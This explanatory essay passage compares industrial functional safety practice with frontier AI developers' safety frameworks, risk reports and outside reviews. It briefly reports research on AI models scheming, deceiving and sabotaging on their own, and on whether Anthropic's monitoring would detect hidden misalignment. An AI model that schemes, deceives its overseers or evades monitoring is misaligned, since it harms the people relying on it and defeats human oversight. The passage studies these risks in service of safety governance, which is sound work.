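Researchers and regulators have tried to make the limits more exact. In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed that developers state how much risk they will tolerate, preferably as a probability and a severity. Developers would then turn this tolerance into pairs of thresholds, so that a model that reaches a given capability must have safeguards of a given strength. Engineers derive a SIL in a similar way, but a developer would still need a credible estimate of how capability and safeguards together affect the risk.

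Other numbers cover only part of what a SIL requires. Clymer and colleagues, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets a severity but no tolerable frequency. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that a training method cut the rate of scheming from more than 10% to less than 1%. Those rates measure how often bad behaviour occurred in tests, not how often harm would occur in use.

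In 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi. This estimate measures a capability that could make other risks grow faster. The failure limit in the Chinese plan for automated driving is closer to a SIL than this estimate is, but a car's use and failures are much easier to define than those of a general-purpose model.

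### Are developers' frameworks safety plans?

A safety plan covers the work on one project, while a developer's safety framework covers many models and mostly describes how the company will decide whether a model is safe enough. The EU published a third kind of document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models.

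| | Safety plan under IEC 61508 | Anthropic's policy, version 3 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the minimum content | A standards committee | Anthropic | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval |
| What leads to stricter work | A higher SIL | Greater capabilities | Risk tiers that each developer defines, mainly by capability |
| Regular evidence | Records of each activity, and assessment reports | A risk report every three to six months | A report to the EU's AI Office before release, with later updates |
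| Outside check | More independence at higher SILs | Anthropic is working towards regular outside reviews | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions |

A company under IEC 61508 also writes its own plan and may revise it, but the revised plan must still meet a standard that the company does not control. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. This freedom lets Anthropic respond quickly when a new model makes an old threshold useless, but it also lets Anthropic relax a rule that has become inconvenient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not show that the risk was under control.

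The EU code is harder to relax because a single company cannot rewrite it. Signatories must assess four kinds of severe risk throughout a model's life: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also define measurable risk tiers and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. But each company chooses its own tiers, so two companies can both follow the code and accept different levels of risk, as providers of high-risk systems can under the AI Act.

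Until harmonised standards for these models exist, developers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Only a harmonised standard would give them the stronger presumption of conformity.

### Arguing at release or from the beginning

Since 2024, AI researchers have sketched safety cases for frontier models. Feakins and colleagues argue that many of these use the engineering term but leave out much of the engineering practice. They typically give reasons why a finished model is safe to release, for example that testers could not get it to do anything catastrophic. Engineers start a safety case at the design stage and continue it until the owner retires the system. To show that an aircraft engine is safe, they rely on the decisions they made while designing it as well as on a bird strike test.

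For a language model, those decisions include what data to leave out of training and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Testing at release can reveal a bad decision, but changing it then may mean retraining the model. Assessors of process plants have the same problem when the first assessment is just before start-up.

To illustrate the kind of case they want, Feakins and colleagues outline one for two hazardous events, deception by a model and help with weapons of mass destruction. They divide the argument for each event into development, deployment and the period after deployment. The evidence comes from published research on various models, so the outline shows how to arrange an argument but not whether any particular model would pass.

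The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have partial answers. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions but say developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps throughout a system's life. Hilton and colleagues include development and propose a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that separate cases would hide how one stage affects another. Benjamin Hilton also supervised Mylius's STPA study, which suggests that AI safety researchers and safety engineers have started to learn from each other.

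Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that safety cases encourage bad reasoning. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. According to Mylius, he also doubts that AI companies will produce cases that justify high confidence, because security and deception are such difficult problems. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk during development. The Nimrod safety case shows why Greenblatt's concern is reasonable, since it started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

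Companies have begun to publish arguments about real models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out a longer argument in numbered claims. It draws on how Anthropic trained the models, its experience with earlier models, and monitoring during internal use, so it provides some of what Feakins and colleagues ask for.

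Anthropic's argument from earlier models resembles the one engineers make from a method's track record. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, ten earlier models without severe hidden misalignment would give a probability of only 0.92 that the next one is also free of it. This figure holds only if Anthropic knows that all ten were free of it and the new model is similar to them. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may change suddenly as they grow.

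Anthropic states its main claims in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which are hard to combine. It says that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these to mean 1% and 70% gets a remaining risk of 0.3%. Someone who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets about 2.3%, more than seven times as much.

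### What an outside review found

METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

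Anthropic cannot apply a safety conclusion that depends on one model's limited capabilities to a more capable model. Similarly, if a plant is safe because its vessel usually runs at low pressure, the owner can't use the plant's good record to justify raising the pressure.

METR is a separate organisation from Anthropic, which is the degree of independence that IEC 61508 highly recommends at SIL 4. But Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. An assessor of the vessel's shutdown function would normally also look at the underlying records and interview staff. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

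METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed another part of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

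These reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and a link between progress and safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. State agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

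This would bring AI closer to functional safety in one respect, because someone other than the developer could stop the work. It would also address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that developers make their safety arguments too late. But an assessor under IEC 61508 has a standard to check the work against. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits but asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. A company could probably satisfy the wording of the law without revealing much about its risks.

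Some critics think no assessment would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In HSE's terms, he places such systems in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely.

### The model or the application?

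Khlaaf's approach works well when a company builds a specific application with a model. Suppose the plant uses a model to answer technicians' questions about the vessel. The safety team can state who will use it and for what, and identify the danger that a wrong answer could lead someone to close the outlet valve. If that happens, the conventional shutdown function still closes the inlet when the pressure rises. The team doesn't have to know how often the model is wrong in general, but it must make sure that technicians cannot change or switch off the shutdown function on the model's advice alone.

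The plant's analysis can't cover a criminal who uses the same model elsewhere, or harm that occurs while the developer is training the model or using it for research, before the plant buys it. Only the developer can assess these risks early enough. It can treat its own research as a defined application, as Mylius did, but it can't define how an attacker will use the model.

Developers avoid this problem by starting from a few severe outcomes rather than from all possible uses. Anthropic's August report covers three: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. This makes the task finite, but the report's argument then also depends on Anthropic having thought of the important ways each outcome could arise. Hazard analysts have never been able to guarantee this, even for a car or a pressure vessel. The approach also leaves out less extreme harms, such as a missed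 skin cancer, which someone has to analyse for each application.

Dividing the work is therefore more sensible than choosing one approach. Sensor manufacturers and plant owners already do this. The manufacturer shows how it developed and tested the sensor and states the sensor's limits in a manual, and the owner checks whether the sensor suits the vessel. A model's developer could likewise assess the severe risks and tell customers what it has tested. The customer would have less to rely on than the plant owner, though, because a sensor's manual can give a pressure range, while nobody knows how to describe the range within which a language model is reliable.

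The numerical part of the method applies only where something other than the model limits the harm and engineers can measure how well that protection works. In the plant, the shutdown function and relief valve limit the harm. Some protections against misuse are also outside the model, such as software updates that close security gaps and checks on people who order dangerous materials. The developer controls few of these protections and has little data on how often they fail, so it cannot simply multiply their risk reduction factors as the plant's engineers do.
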